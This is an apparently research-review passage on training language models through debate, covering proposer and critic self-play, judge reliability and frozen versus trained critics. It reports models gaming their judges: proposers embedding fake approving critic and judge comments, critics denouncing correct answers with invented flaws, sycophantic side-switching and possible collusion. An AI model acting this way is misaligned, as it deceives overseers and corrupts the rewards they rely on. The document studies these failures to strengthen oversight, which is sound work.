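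This seems to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of each question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, regardless of which models were arguing. If the judge already tended to agree with the debaters, they would win more often when defending their own opinions, even if they argued both sides equally well.

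This explanation also fits a comparison of single arguments by another model, GPT-5, which wasn't told which ones the debater believed. It rated the arguments *against* the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying might take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they don't know whether this applies to AI. The debate questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether persuasion led the judge towards the truth.

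When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in almost every pairing of models. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had found no significant effect of this kind. Irving and colleagues had treated a strong advantage for the last speaker as a sign that a debate isn't tracking the truth.

### Whether the model's own answers improve

The largest gap in this work is that debaters are assigned a side and so never make the decision that matters most in practice, which answer to give. They are rewarded as much for making a wrong answer convincing as for making a right one convincing. Self-play can therefore make a debater better at arguing both sides without changing the answer it would give a user. Michael said in his talk that a supervisor could now reach higher accuracy, but that researchers had yet to train the models to be more accurate.

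QuALITY also leaves little room for the debaters' answers to improve. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the debating model already answered 88% of the hidden-text questions correctly when it could read the text. Quotations also settle disputes unusually reliably, but many important questions, such as whether a research plan is sound, have no text that settles them. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately when debaters could argue but not quote than when they could do both. It was most accurate when they could only quote, so the arguments themselves mostly helped the side with the wrong answer.

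Kenton and colleagues came closer to realistic training with what they call open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent has to defend the other. They compared this with a consultant who also defends its own answer. Debate made the judge slightly less accurate when the model had chosen correctly, but much more likely to notice when it had chosen wrongly. Training on the consultancy verdicts would often have rewarded the model's mistakes, and debate reduced this risk. But Kenton and colleagues selected these cases from existing debates and did no training.

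Letting the model choose which side to defend gives it another way to please the judge. Carro and colleagues described the judge to the models as a person whose opinions conflicted with theirs, then asked which side they wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but rarely switched when they weren't given the description. A proposer trained on verdicts might learn to give whatever answer the judge already believes.

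Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debate differently, to help train a strong model when the only available supervisor is a weaker one. Copies of the strong model debate questions whose correct answers are known, and the weak model learns to answer those questions with the debates as extra information. Several weak models trained this way then label new questions, and the strong model trains on those labels. On a standard set of language tasks, this worked better than weak supervision without debate.

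Lang and colleagues provide some evidence that debates can improve a strong model's answers. However, the strong model learned from labels and earned no reward for winning debates, so their result doesn't show whether self-play would have the same effect.

Another limitation is the small amount of training. Arnesen and colleagues' two rounds of data collection involved about 20,000 verdicts, far fewer than the millions of games AlphaGo Zero played, so their debaters had little time to discover rare weaknesses in the judge. Reinforcement learning runs in 2026 trained a proposer that chooses its own answer, so researchers could measure both how often the proposer is right and whether the judge can still tell when it is.

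## Does a trained critic keep the judge from being exploited?

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a model as both proposer and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They compared their results with a smaller experiment of the same kind by Wells and colleagues, who used openly available models. Both teams based the rewards on the judge's verdicts and used the correct answers only for measurement.

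In the smaller experiment, the critic learned to fool the judge, but in Google DeepMind's experiment, the judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one.

### How the two experiments worked

Both teams had one player propose a solution and the other criticise it. Wells and colleagues preferred this to a contest between two answers because players who choose their own answers often pick the same one, and then either agree or argue about irrelevant details.

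Wells and colleagues used the harder problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The players were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In the short version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. The long version added a reply by the proposer and a closing statement by the critic. Each training run cost roughly $250 and had about 100 steps of 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems. The total was around 51,000 debates per run, more than twice the number of verdicts used to train Arnesen and colleagues' debaters.

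Kenton and colleagues used a private set of problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that accuracy but soon exceeded it.

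In the main experiment, each debate had only two turns, a solution and a critique. For each problem, the training software picked one of these turns at random and sampled several versions of it. Sampled critiques all responded to the same solution, while each sampled solution received its own critique. About half of the training therefore went into proposing and half into criticising. Both players could reason before writing, and neither the opponent nor the judge saw this reasoning.

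Both teams also trained one proposer with the same judge but no critic, which is a form of consultancy, and another with RLVR. They expected the RLVR proposer to reach roughly the best accuracy possible through training.

### Measuring whether the judge can still tell

The correlation that Kenton and colleagues used to track the judge is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines four counts. TP is the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, FN the number of correct answers it rejects, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP the number of wrong answers it accepts. The formula is

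MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect judge scores 1. As an illustration, suppose three judges each see 100 answers, of which 75 are correct:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 77% | 0.24 |
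| Fooled by the critic | 35 of 75 | 1 of 25 | 59% | 0.38 |

The judge's MCC falls whether the proposer or the critic fools it. The judge fooled by the proposer gives more correct verdicts than the one fooled by the critic, but has a lower MCC.

### A critic that denounced every answer

Wells and colleagues found that the proposer became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, it ended up more accurate after debate training than after consultancy, but less accurate than after RLVR, as they had expected.

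The judge did much worse. In the long version of the debate, the share of right verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts show that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. Sometimes the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

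The proposer could still improve when the judge rejected most of its solutions, because training rewarded it for solutions that did better than its other attempts at the same problem.

Some researchers think a dishonest critic may be acceptable, as long as the proposer's answers get better. Kenton and colleagues point out that users will receive only the proposer's first answer. They compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty.

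This position is reasonable, but it assumes that false objections count against good and bad answers about equally. Developers couldn't easily check this assumption on problems without known answers. They would see the judge rejecting more solutions, but that could also happen because the critic had become better at finding mistakes.

The evidence that debate made the proposer more accurate than consultancy did is also weak, because Wells and colleagues ran each condition only once and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. Their finding about spurious critiques is more convincing, because it came from reading the debates and also appeared with a second judge.

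### The advantage of speaking last

Wells and colleagues blame the spurious critiques on two features of the game. The critic earns its reward only when the judge rejects the answer, so it has no reason to admit that an answer is correct. It also speaks last in both versions, which gives false accusations a better chance of working because the proposer cannot rebut the final one.

The critic would have an advantage even if the judge weighed every turn equally. Kenton and colleagues note that the critic can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Suppose there are ten kinds of false objection, and each has an independent 10% chance of fooling the judge about a particular solution. For 65% of correct solutions, at least one objection would fool the judge, and a critic who can predict which ones will work can choose it. The proposer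 would have to answer all ten in advance.

Wells and colleagues suggest having both players write their closing statements at the same time, or penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. They did not test either change, and they don't know whether these would make the game robust or just lead to subtler tricks.

### What the critic changed at Google DeepMind

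The main results of Kenton and colleagues are for problems that the model had not trained on:

| Source of the reward | Peak proposer accuracy | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Known answers (RLVR) | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Training with debate reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training on known answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap, but this is only about two percentage points.

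The later collapse without a critic matters more. The judge's MCC fell steadily as the proposer learned to win approval for wrong answers, and the proposer then became less accurate. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Developers who don't know the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, because the reward keeps rising. They would reach 72.6% without a critic only if they happened to stop training at the right time, so in practice the benefit of debate could be much larger than two points.

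The two-point difference warrants caution. The figure for training without a critic pools three runs, the figure for debate pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, and the RLVR figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but this treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence. Answers to an easy problem tend to be right together, so there is less evidence than the calculation assumes, and they acknowledge that the probability is overconfident. They also chose the best point in each run using the same problems on which they report accuracy, which makes every peak look somewhat better than it was.

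These objections apply less to the collapse, because it was a sustained decline and didn't depend on picking the best moment. Kenton and colleagues also report that, in every set-up they tried, a model trained on the judge's verdicts without an opponent learned to exploit the judge.

Debate also made the model take longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training went into solving problems and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable. The two roles share the same weights, so learning one may interfere with learning the other.

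### What the players learned to write

Kenton and colleagues found that, without a critic, the proposer learned to include comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic and approved of its work. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, took mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the same period and became more superficial.

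In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary finishes letter 8 before lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 must come first in the afternoon and answered 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, so the correct answer is 704. The proposer followed its solution with an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the argument easy to follow. The real judge accepted the answer.

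With a critic, the proposer didn't show the same tricks late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. This may be partly because making up a critic who approves of the answer is less useful when a real critic is about to disagree with it.

The critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out the proposer's skipped steps or unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Quibbling sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority.

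Two debates from late in training show the critic at its best and worst. In the first, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression and calculated it at a point that no positive real numbers could reach. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer. In the second, the proposer correctly found both values of x that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of contradicting itself about the case where the first term is zero, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the answer.

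Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect on the critic because the reward overrode them. One prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under both prompts.

Kenton and colleagues also tried to protect the judge without adding a critic. When they showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the proposer learned to exploit it even faster, because the judge's preference often had little to do with correctness. When they required solutions in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary training without a critic. This counts against the idea that splitting an argument into small pieces makes it safe to judge, although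 the judge here still had to evaluate the whole solution at once.

### Word limits and the balance of the game

These results depended on keeping critiques short. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in the early runs without a word limit. This is probably because a proposer that loses almost every debate can learn little from the verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues limited the text that the critic showed the judge to 50, 100 or 150 words, and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately for as long as it needed to find a mistake. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. The proposer's accuracy stayed stable even then.

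A word limit removes one way of exploiting the judge, but it doesn't make the critic honest. Within its limit, the critic still used bold text and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic, irrefutable" flaws. The researchers knew which bias to guard against because they had already seen the critic exploit it. They say that balancing the game takes care and repeated attempts.

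Short critiques also leave less room to explain subtle mistakes, so Kenton and colleagues hope to find rules or judges that allow longer critiques without letting the critic dominate.

### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues also made the judge much weaker by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words. The judge could then barely solve the problems itself and had to rely on what the players wrote.

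With this judge, the critic mostly invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Having a critic was still better than having none, but this judge's MCC was much less stable than the standard judge's.

Letting the proposer reply to the critique improved both the MCC and the proposer's accuracy. With this extra turn, the weakened judge produced almost the same proposer accuracy as the standard judge without it. The weakened judge's MCC was lower but declined at a similar rate, so Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start.

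In one debate, the critic told the judge to look closely at the proposer's calculation of a derivative, without naming any mistake. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge accepted this. Many other replies used bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when the proposer replied.

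The experiment can't show whether the reply helped by giving the judge more information or by taking the last word away from the critic. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from replies with the standard judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise found that replies neither improved nor worsened verdicts on code and logic problems with untrained players. Most of the benefit in that study came from the critic's opening statement of whether the answer was right.

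### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of whether training on the judge's verdicts corrects a model initially disposed to mislead the judge. They instructed the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it followed these instructions, sometimes clumsily. In one solution, it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

With the instruction, accuracy started much lower than usual but rose to about the usual peak, whether or not there was a critic. The proposer had learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because winning that way was easier than hiding a mistake. As before, the judge was harder to exploit with a critic.

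In another test with the weakened judge, they told the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. Training did not correct this behaviour. The critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed them, but the proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate with that judge. Wells and colleagues similarly saw the proposer improve while the critic misled the judge.

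Brown, Kirch and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they told the players to answer wrongly on only one topic. They used the same base model as Wells and colleagues, but with general-knowledge questions instead of mathematics. They first trained the model to answer every question wrongly. During debate training, they prompted both players to keep giving wrong answers to health questions, which made up about 14% of the total, and to answer the rest normally.

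The proposer soon recovered on the other topics, but much more slowly on health, and longer debates slowed that recovery further. The judges usually penalised the wrong answers, and the choice of judge made little difference, so fooled judges weren't the main cause of the slow recovery. The players also agreed less often on health questions than on others, which is evidence against collusion.

Brown and colleagues think the instruction stopped learning from carrying over between topics. When they trained only on the other topics, accuracy on health barely improved, but once they removed the instruction, it improved almost as much as accuracy on the other topics. When half of the training questions were about health, the proposer recovered as fast on health as on the other topics. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the instruction applied to every problem, so the model had an incentive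 to abandon it in every debate. A tendency to mislead on rare topics could last much longer, even with a judge who recognises wrong answers.

In a separate experiment, Brown and colleagues studied critics that fail to object. They trained a small model to accept false health claims, so that it caught only 8% of them, and then used simulated judges to reward it for correct assessments. When the judge penalised every missed lie, the critic was catching about 74% by the end of training and still improving, while a critic without the initial flaw caught about 90%. The more often the judge let missed lies pass, the further the flawed critic remained behind the unflawed one.

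Neither kind of test covers a model that hides its intentions. Kenton and colleagues accept that two misaligned players could collude to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training before the model is misaligned enough to try.

### Why the critic stopped improving

Debate training kept the proposer's accuracy near its peak, but never matched the accuracy of RLVR. The proposer's accuracy levelled off around the time it stopped getting better at winning, and the critic had stopped improving earlier. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of cycling.

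The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions when rewarded using known answers, so its early halt wasn't due to a lack of ability. However, it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

That task is harder than the critic's usual one, because the critic has to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The judge is also instructed to rule only on whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a mistake in the reasoning can still end in the right answer. So even after the critic exposes a mistake, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to decide who won. Debate is supposed to spare the judge this work by reducing the dispute to one small step.

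This could limit how much a critic can help, even if it always finds the mistake.

### Why the two experiments differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that a direct comparison can't identify the cause:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the start | Already high on these problems | Much left to learn |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | Much longer |
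| Weights trained | A small added set | All |
| Length of a critique | At most 768 tokens, or under 600 words | At most 50 to 150 words |
| Who spoke last | Critic | Critic in the main experiment |
| Judge during training | Rejected more and more correct answers | Remained reliable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues think starting skill matters most. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems and recognise most mistakes, so it may have had little left to learn except persuasion. Kenton and colleagues think this is also why Wells and colleagues restricted private reasoning, a limit that artificially weakened the model. A critic that can't reason for long may also find it easier to bluff than to check a solution. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team varied starting skill or the length of private reasoning on its own.

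*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did examine the critic's starting skill, though without training the critic. It found that debate helps only if the critic is better at recognising correct answers than the judge alone. A lack of starting skill probably doesn't explain the spurious critiques, since Wells and colleagues' critic was a much stronger model than their weak judge. A critic can be good enough to help at the start and still learn to mislead the judge later.

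The number of trained weights also differs, and its effect is untested. It isn't clear whether training all the weights would help or hurt, because it could make both mathematics and tricks easier to learn.

Word limits on critiques have the best support. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic came to dominate the game without such limits, and Wells and colleagues allowed critiques about four times as long as the longest limit Kenton and colleagues tested. But the evidence for limits comes from preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, and nobody has reported repeating the smaller experiment by Wells and colleagues with a 150-word limit.

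The last-mover advantage can't fully explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. The advantage may matter more when the judge is weak. Their weakened judge was misled by bluffs much as the small Llama judge was, and letting the proposer speak last helped.

Both teams used mathematics, where a judge can often check a claim by working through it. Kenton and colleagues expect good arguments to be much harder to tell from persuasive ones on questions about values or open-ended research, where they have not yet tested whether a critic protects the judge.

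## Does the critic have to learn during training?

When Kenton and colleagues added a critic, they changed two things at once. The judge now read a criticism of every solution, and the critic improved alongside the proposer. Only the critic's improvement depends on self-play, so researchers can test whether it matters by freezing the critic's weights while the proposer trains. A frozen critic still writes a new critique of each solution but never gets better at it. If the proposer ends up as accurate as it does with a critic that learns, debate's benefit comes from having criticism and not from the increasingly difficult curriculum that self-play provides.

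There are reasons both for and against training the critic. A frozen critic and a frozen judge form a fixed source of reward, and Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any such source, however intelligent. The proposer might learn which mistakes this particular critic overlooks. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic. But a critic that learns can learn to mislead the judge, as it did in the smaller of the two mathematics experiments. Elasky and colleagues also found that untrained critics improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge.

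### Selecting answers instead of training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, studied the question without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, in which the proposer defends its solution. That is more than 50,000 texts per question and costs about $500. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether each solution was correct. The score for each exchange was the judge's probability of answering "yes" divided by its total probability of answering "yes" or "no".

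Arcadia Alignment then used best-of-N selection in place of training, as Khan and colleagues had. Khan and colleagues assigned their debaters answers to argue for, but Arcadia Alignment let the proposer choose its own answer and measured how often it was right. The team could also apply stronger selection to one player than to the other, which is hard to do in self-play.

A small example shows how the procedure works. Suppose there are two solutions, one correct and one wrong, with two critiques of each. The judge gives these scores to the proposer:

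| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| After the weak critique | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| After the strong critique | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With best-of-2 selection for both players, the calculation starts with the critic:

1. The critic draws two critiques of a solution at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeps the one that leaves the proposer with the lower score. It therefore uses the strong critique three quarters of the time.
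2. The value of each solution is its average score against this critic. The correct solution is worth 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.625, and the wrong one 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6.
3. The proposer draws two solutions in the same way and keeps the one with the higher value. It therefore gives the correct solution three quarters of the time, so proposer accuracy is 75%.

Without selection, the critic uses both critiques equally often. The correct solution is then worth 0.65 and the wrong one 0.7, so the proposer picks the correct one only 25% of the time. It does equally badly with no critic.

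Better critiques help here because they change which solution is ahead. If the strong critique had instead cut the wrong solution's score to 0.2, that solution's expected score would be 0.55 even with an unselected critic, and the correct solution would already be ahead. Proposer accuracy would then be 75% with or without selection for the critic.

In a pool of N items ranked from worst (1) to best (N), best-of-n picks the item with rank k with probability

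(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

This is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above k, minus the chance that they all rank below k. The formula let the team calculate the effect of any amount of selection from the same pool of texts. Rebuttals add another level to the calculation, where the proposer picks the reply that raises its score most.

### Adding a critic helped, but selecting better critiques didn't

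The main experiment used 28 questions on which Sonnet 4.6 was right between 5% and 60% of the time. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about coloured grids) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the proof-checking language Lean).

On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone led to judge hacking, in which the proposer wins more often but is right less often. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic countered judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, lowering the proposer's win rate and raising its accuracy.

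However, using the best of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no detectable difference. Selecting better rebuttals didn't help noticeably either. The results were similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean proofs, even though the proposer won more often there. The judge couldn't run Lean's checks and had to predict whether a proof would pass them, so a confident defence may have persuaded it to accept broken proofs.

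The team also checked whether debate helped only because it produced more text. They let the proposer think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined, then selected its solutions by the judge's score alone. Debate still did better on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

The averages hide differences between questions. Selecting better critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly because the better critiques contained an input on which the program fails. It hurt on another problem because even the best critiques contained no such input.

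In one of the problems where it helped, a walker moves at random on a tree with N branches of length M, and the program must calculate the average number of steps the walker takes to visit every point. The proposer guessed the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1) because it fitted the one example provided. In a weak critique, the critic tried two branches of length 1, got 6 steps, and concluded that the formula happened to be right in this case. The judge still gave the proposer a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic tried the same input and got 4 steps, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

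The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first endpoint, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other endpoint. The strong critique therefore led the judge to the right verdict with a wrong calculation. A judge that can't check the arithmetic might also reject a correct program because of a wrong calculation stated just as confidently.

A follow-up analysis posted below the team's report compared two ways to use extra critiques. The first averages the judge's scores over all of them, which gives a more reliable estimate of how well a solution stands up to criticism. The second keeps only the most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. This suggests developers could get much of the benefit by sampling several critiques from a frozen critic.

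### Why the null result is weak evidence

Arcadia Alignment's range of uncertainty included both no effect and a modest benefit from training the critic, so it doesn't claim to have shown that the training is useless. With only ten programming problems, a single problem can move the average by up to ten percentage points. Sampling noise also grows with selection, because the result depends on fewer texts. For example, a best-of-10 critic uses one of the five most damaging of 50 critiques about 65% of the time.

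The proposer may also have been under too little selection pressure for a better critic to matter. In most tests with a critic, the proposer's accuracy was still rising or already near its ceiling at the strongest selection the team tried. A better critic would be most useful after the proposer has learned to get past the ordinary one. The team argues that the pressure was substantial because selection raised win rates by more than 20 percentage points and produced judge hacking when there was no critic. But this evidence shows only that the pressure was enough to exploit a judge working without a critic.

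Best-of-N also treats every question separately, so it can't show whether a proposer in training would learn a general way of getting past a frozen critic.

The most important limitation is that the proposer never learned. The critic was the same model, so the proposer could not become too strong for it, and the experiment couldn't test the value of a curriculum that gets harder as the proposer improves.

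To save money, the team also had the debaters write without private reasoning. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. Training might teach a critic to avoid this, but selecting from the 50 critiques can help only if some of them already avoid it.

### Fixed and improving opponents in games with rules

Evidence from actual training comes from games whose rules decide the winner. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified game with three cards), and a trading game, rewarding them only for the result of each game.

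The models also improved on reasoning tests unrelated to the games. A 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while imitating 25,000 winning games played by a larger model raised it to only 39.7%. Liu and colleagues think the models learned habits from the games that also help in mathematics, such as going through cases one by one. A Llama model that had already been trained to follow instructions gained only 2 points, so some of the larger gains may reflect how little training the other models had received.

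To test whether the opponent had to improve, they trained the same model on poker for 400 steps against four opponents. One was its current self, one played random valid moves, and two were fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. The model trained by self-play scored about 40% on the mathematics tests and 45% on the general ones, 5 and 3 percentage points more than the model trained against Gemini, the best of the fixed opponents.

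Training against the random player failed completely, but this is weak evidence about the value of a curriculum. The random player never made an invalid move, so the model could win only by writing all its moves in the correct format, which it had not yet learned to do. The fixed language models sometimes made invalid moves, which gave the model some early wins.

The results against Gemini are more informative:

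| Training step | Win rate against Gemini, when training against it | Win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier, in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

At the start, the model lost every game to Gemini and had nothing to learn from, as the product P(1 − P) predicts. But the product was 0.234 at both later points, close to its maximum of 0.25, so a mismatch in skill explains only the slow start. Liu and colleagues think the model then learned to exploit Gemini's particular habits, which didn't help it on the reasoning tests. Another possible explanation is that the model never caught up after the slow start.

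A frozen critic might do less harm in debate than a fixed opponent does in poker. Almost all the difficulty in poker comes from the opponent, but a proposer in a debate also has to solve the problem, so it can keep learning from hard problems even if its critic stays the same.

Liu and colleagues also had to adjust self-play because the two sides of a game can have different chances of winning. They kept a running average of each side's results and rewarded the model for beating that average. Without this adjustment, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 steps, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. A proposer and a critic that share weights are at least as unequal, so a badly balanced training run could make a learning critic look worse than it should.

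### A frozen critic in front of a reliable checker

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen critic with a trained one. One model wrote short biographies, and a critic named one fact in each that it expected to be wrong. An automatic check against Wikipedia then decided who won, so the critic had no judge to persuade and could win only by finding a real mistake.

| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
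|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The writer trained against the frozen critic had as high a share of correct facts as the writer trained against the critic that kept learning. But it had partly learned to say less, while the other writer included more correct facts than before. The frozen critic also became much worse at finding mistakes. Late in training, about 81% of the facts it challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. If about 18% of the facts were wrong, as in the final biographies, the frozen critic did little better than picking facts at random.

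Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model wrote programs and the critic proposed tests that the programs might fail. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The programs written against the trained critic were at least as good, so the difference can't be explained by better programs having fewer errors to find. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the final scores were 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of only two problems. The decline in the frozen critic's tests is therefore stronger evidence than the scores.

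These results support the worry that a proposer will outgrow a frozen critic. They don't show that training the critic is worthwhile in debate, because the experiments had a reliable checker, which removes the main danger of training the critic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's verdicts on the biographies with random ones, the share of correct facts ended slightly below its starting level, even though the critic was learning.

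### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would repeat one debate training run with three kinds of critic: one frozen, one replaced by a better version at intervals, and one trained throughout. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Frozen critic | Periodically updated critic | Fully trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism alone provides the benefit | Works as well as the others | Works as well as the others | Works as well as the others |
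| The critic has to keep up with the proposer | Helps at first, then the proposer learns to get past it | Recovers after each update | Keeps working |
| A learning critic mainly learns to mislead the judge | Leaves the judge most reliable | Makes the judge somewhat less reliable | Makes the judge least reliable |

The last two explanations could both be true, in which case occasional updates to the critic might work best. Researchers would therefore have to measure the accuracy of both the proposer and the judge's verdicts.

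The proposer should receive the same amount of training in every run. Kenton and colleagues devoted about half of their training to the critic, so freezing the critic without any other change could give the proposer twice as much training. The two players should also have separate weights. If they share weights, learning to criticise solutions might make the model better at mathematics, and a trained critic could then appear to help even if its critiques were useless to the judge.

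The runs would have to continue well past the point where a proposer with no critic starts to get worse, since a frozen critic might fail only later. Researchers could then train a new critic against each final proposer. If the new critic quickly found mistakes that the frozen critic had missed, the proposer had learned to exploit the frozen critic's weaknesses.

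## Does a stronger judge prevent exploitation?

Developers could also use a better judge to prevent exploitation. How much this helps depends on why players can exploit judges. According to the gap hypothesis, exploitation depends on how much more capable the players are than the judge. According to the judge-reliability hypothesis, it depends on how prone the judge is to mistakes, however capable the players are.

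The difference matters most when the judge is a person. Developers can replace a model judge with a newer one, but people won't become much better at judging while debaters keep improving. If the gap hypothesis is right, someone who judges today's debaters reliably may be easy to mislead in a few years. If the judge-reliability hypothesis is right, the same person should remain about as hard to mislead, and tests with today's debaters would help predict results with future ones. Both could be partly true, since a judge's weaknesses may stay the same while stronger debaters find more of them.

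Kenton and colleagues link exploitation to the gap in ability between judge and model, describing reward hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the model in training. The proposer did exploit their weakened judge faster, but weakening a judge makes it less reliable as well as widening the gap, so either change could explain the result. Exploitation also doesn't always require superior ability, since the adversary that beat the Go program KataGo loses to human amateurs.

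### Varying the judge and the proposer separately

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two hypotheses by training two proposers against eight judges, with no critic. The proposers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After initial training on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The judges came from four model families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and had to say immediately whether the final answer was right. The more strongly it leaned towards "yes", the higher the proposer's reward.

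An experiment with one proposer can't separate the hypotheses, because switching to a better judge also changes the gap. With two proposers, Wang could compare combinations that had different judges but similar gaps. This crossed design, as Wang calls it, covered 12 of the 16 possible combinations, with two to four training runs for each.

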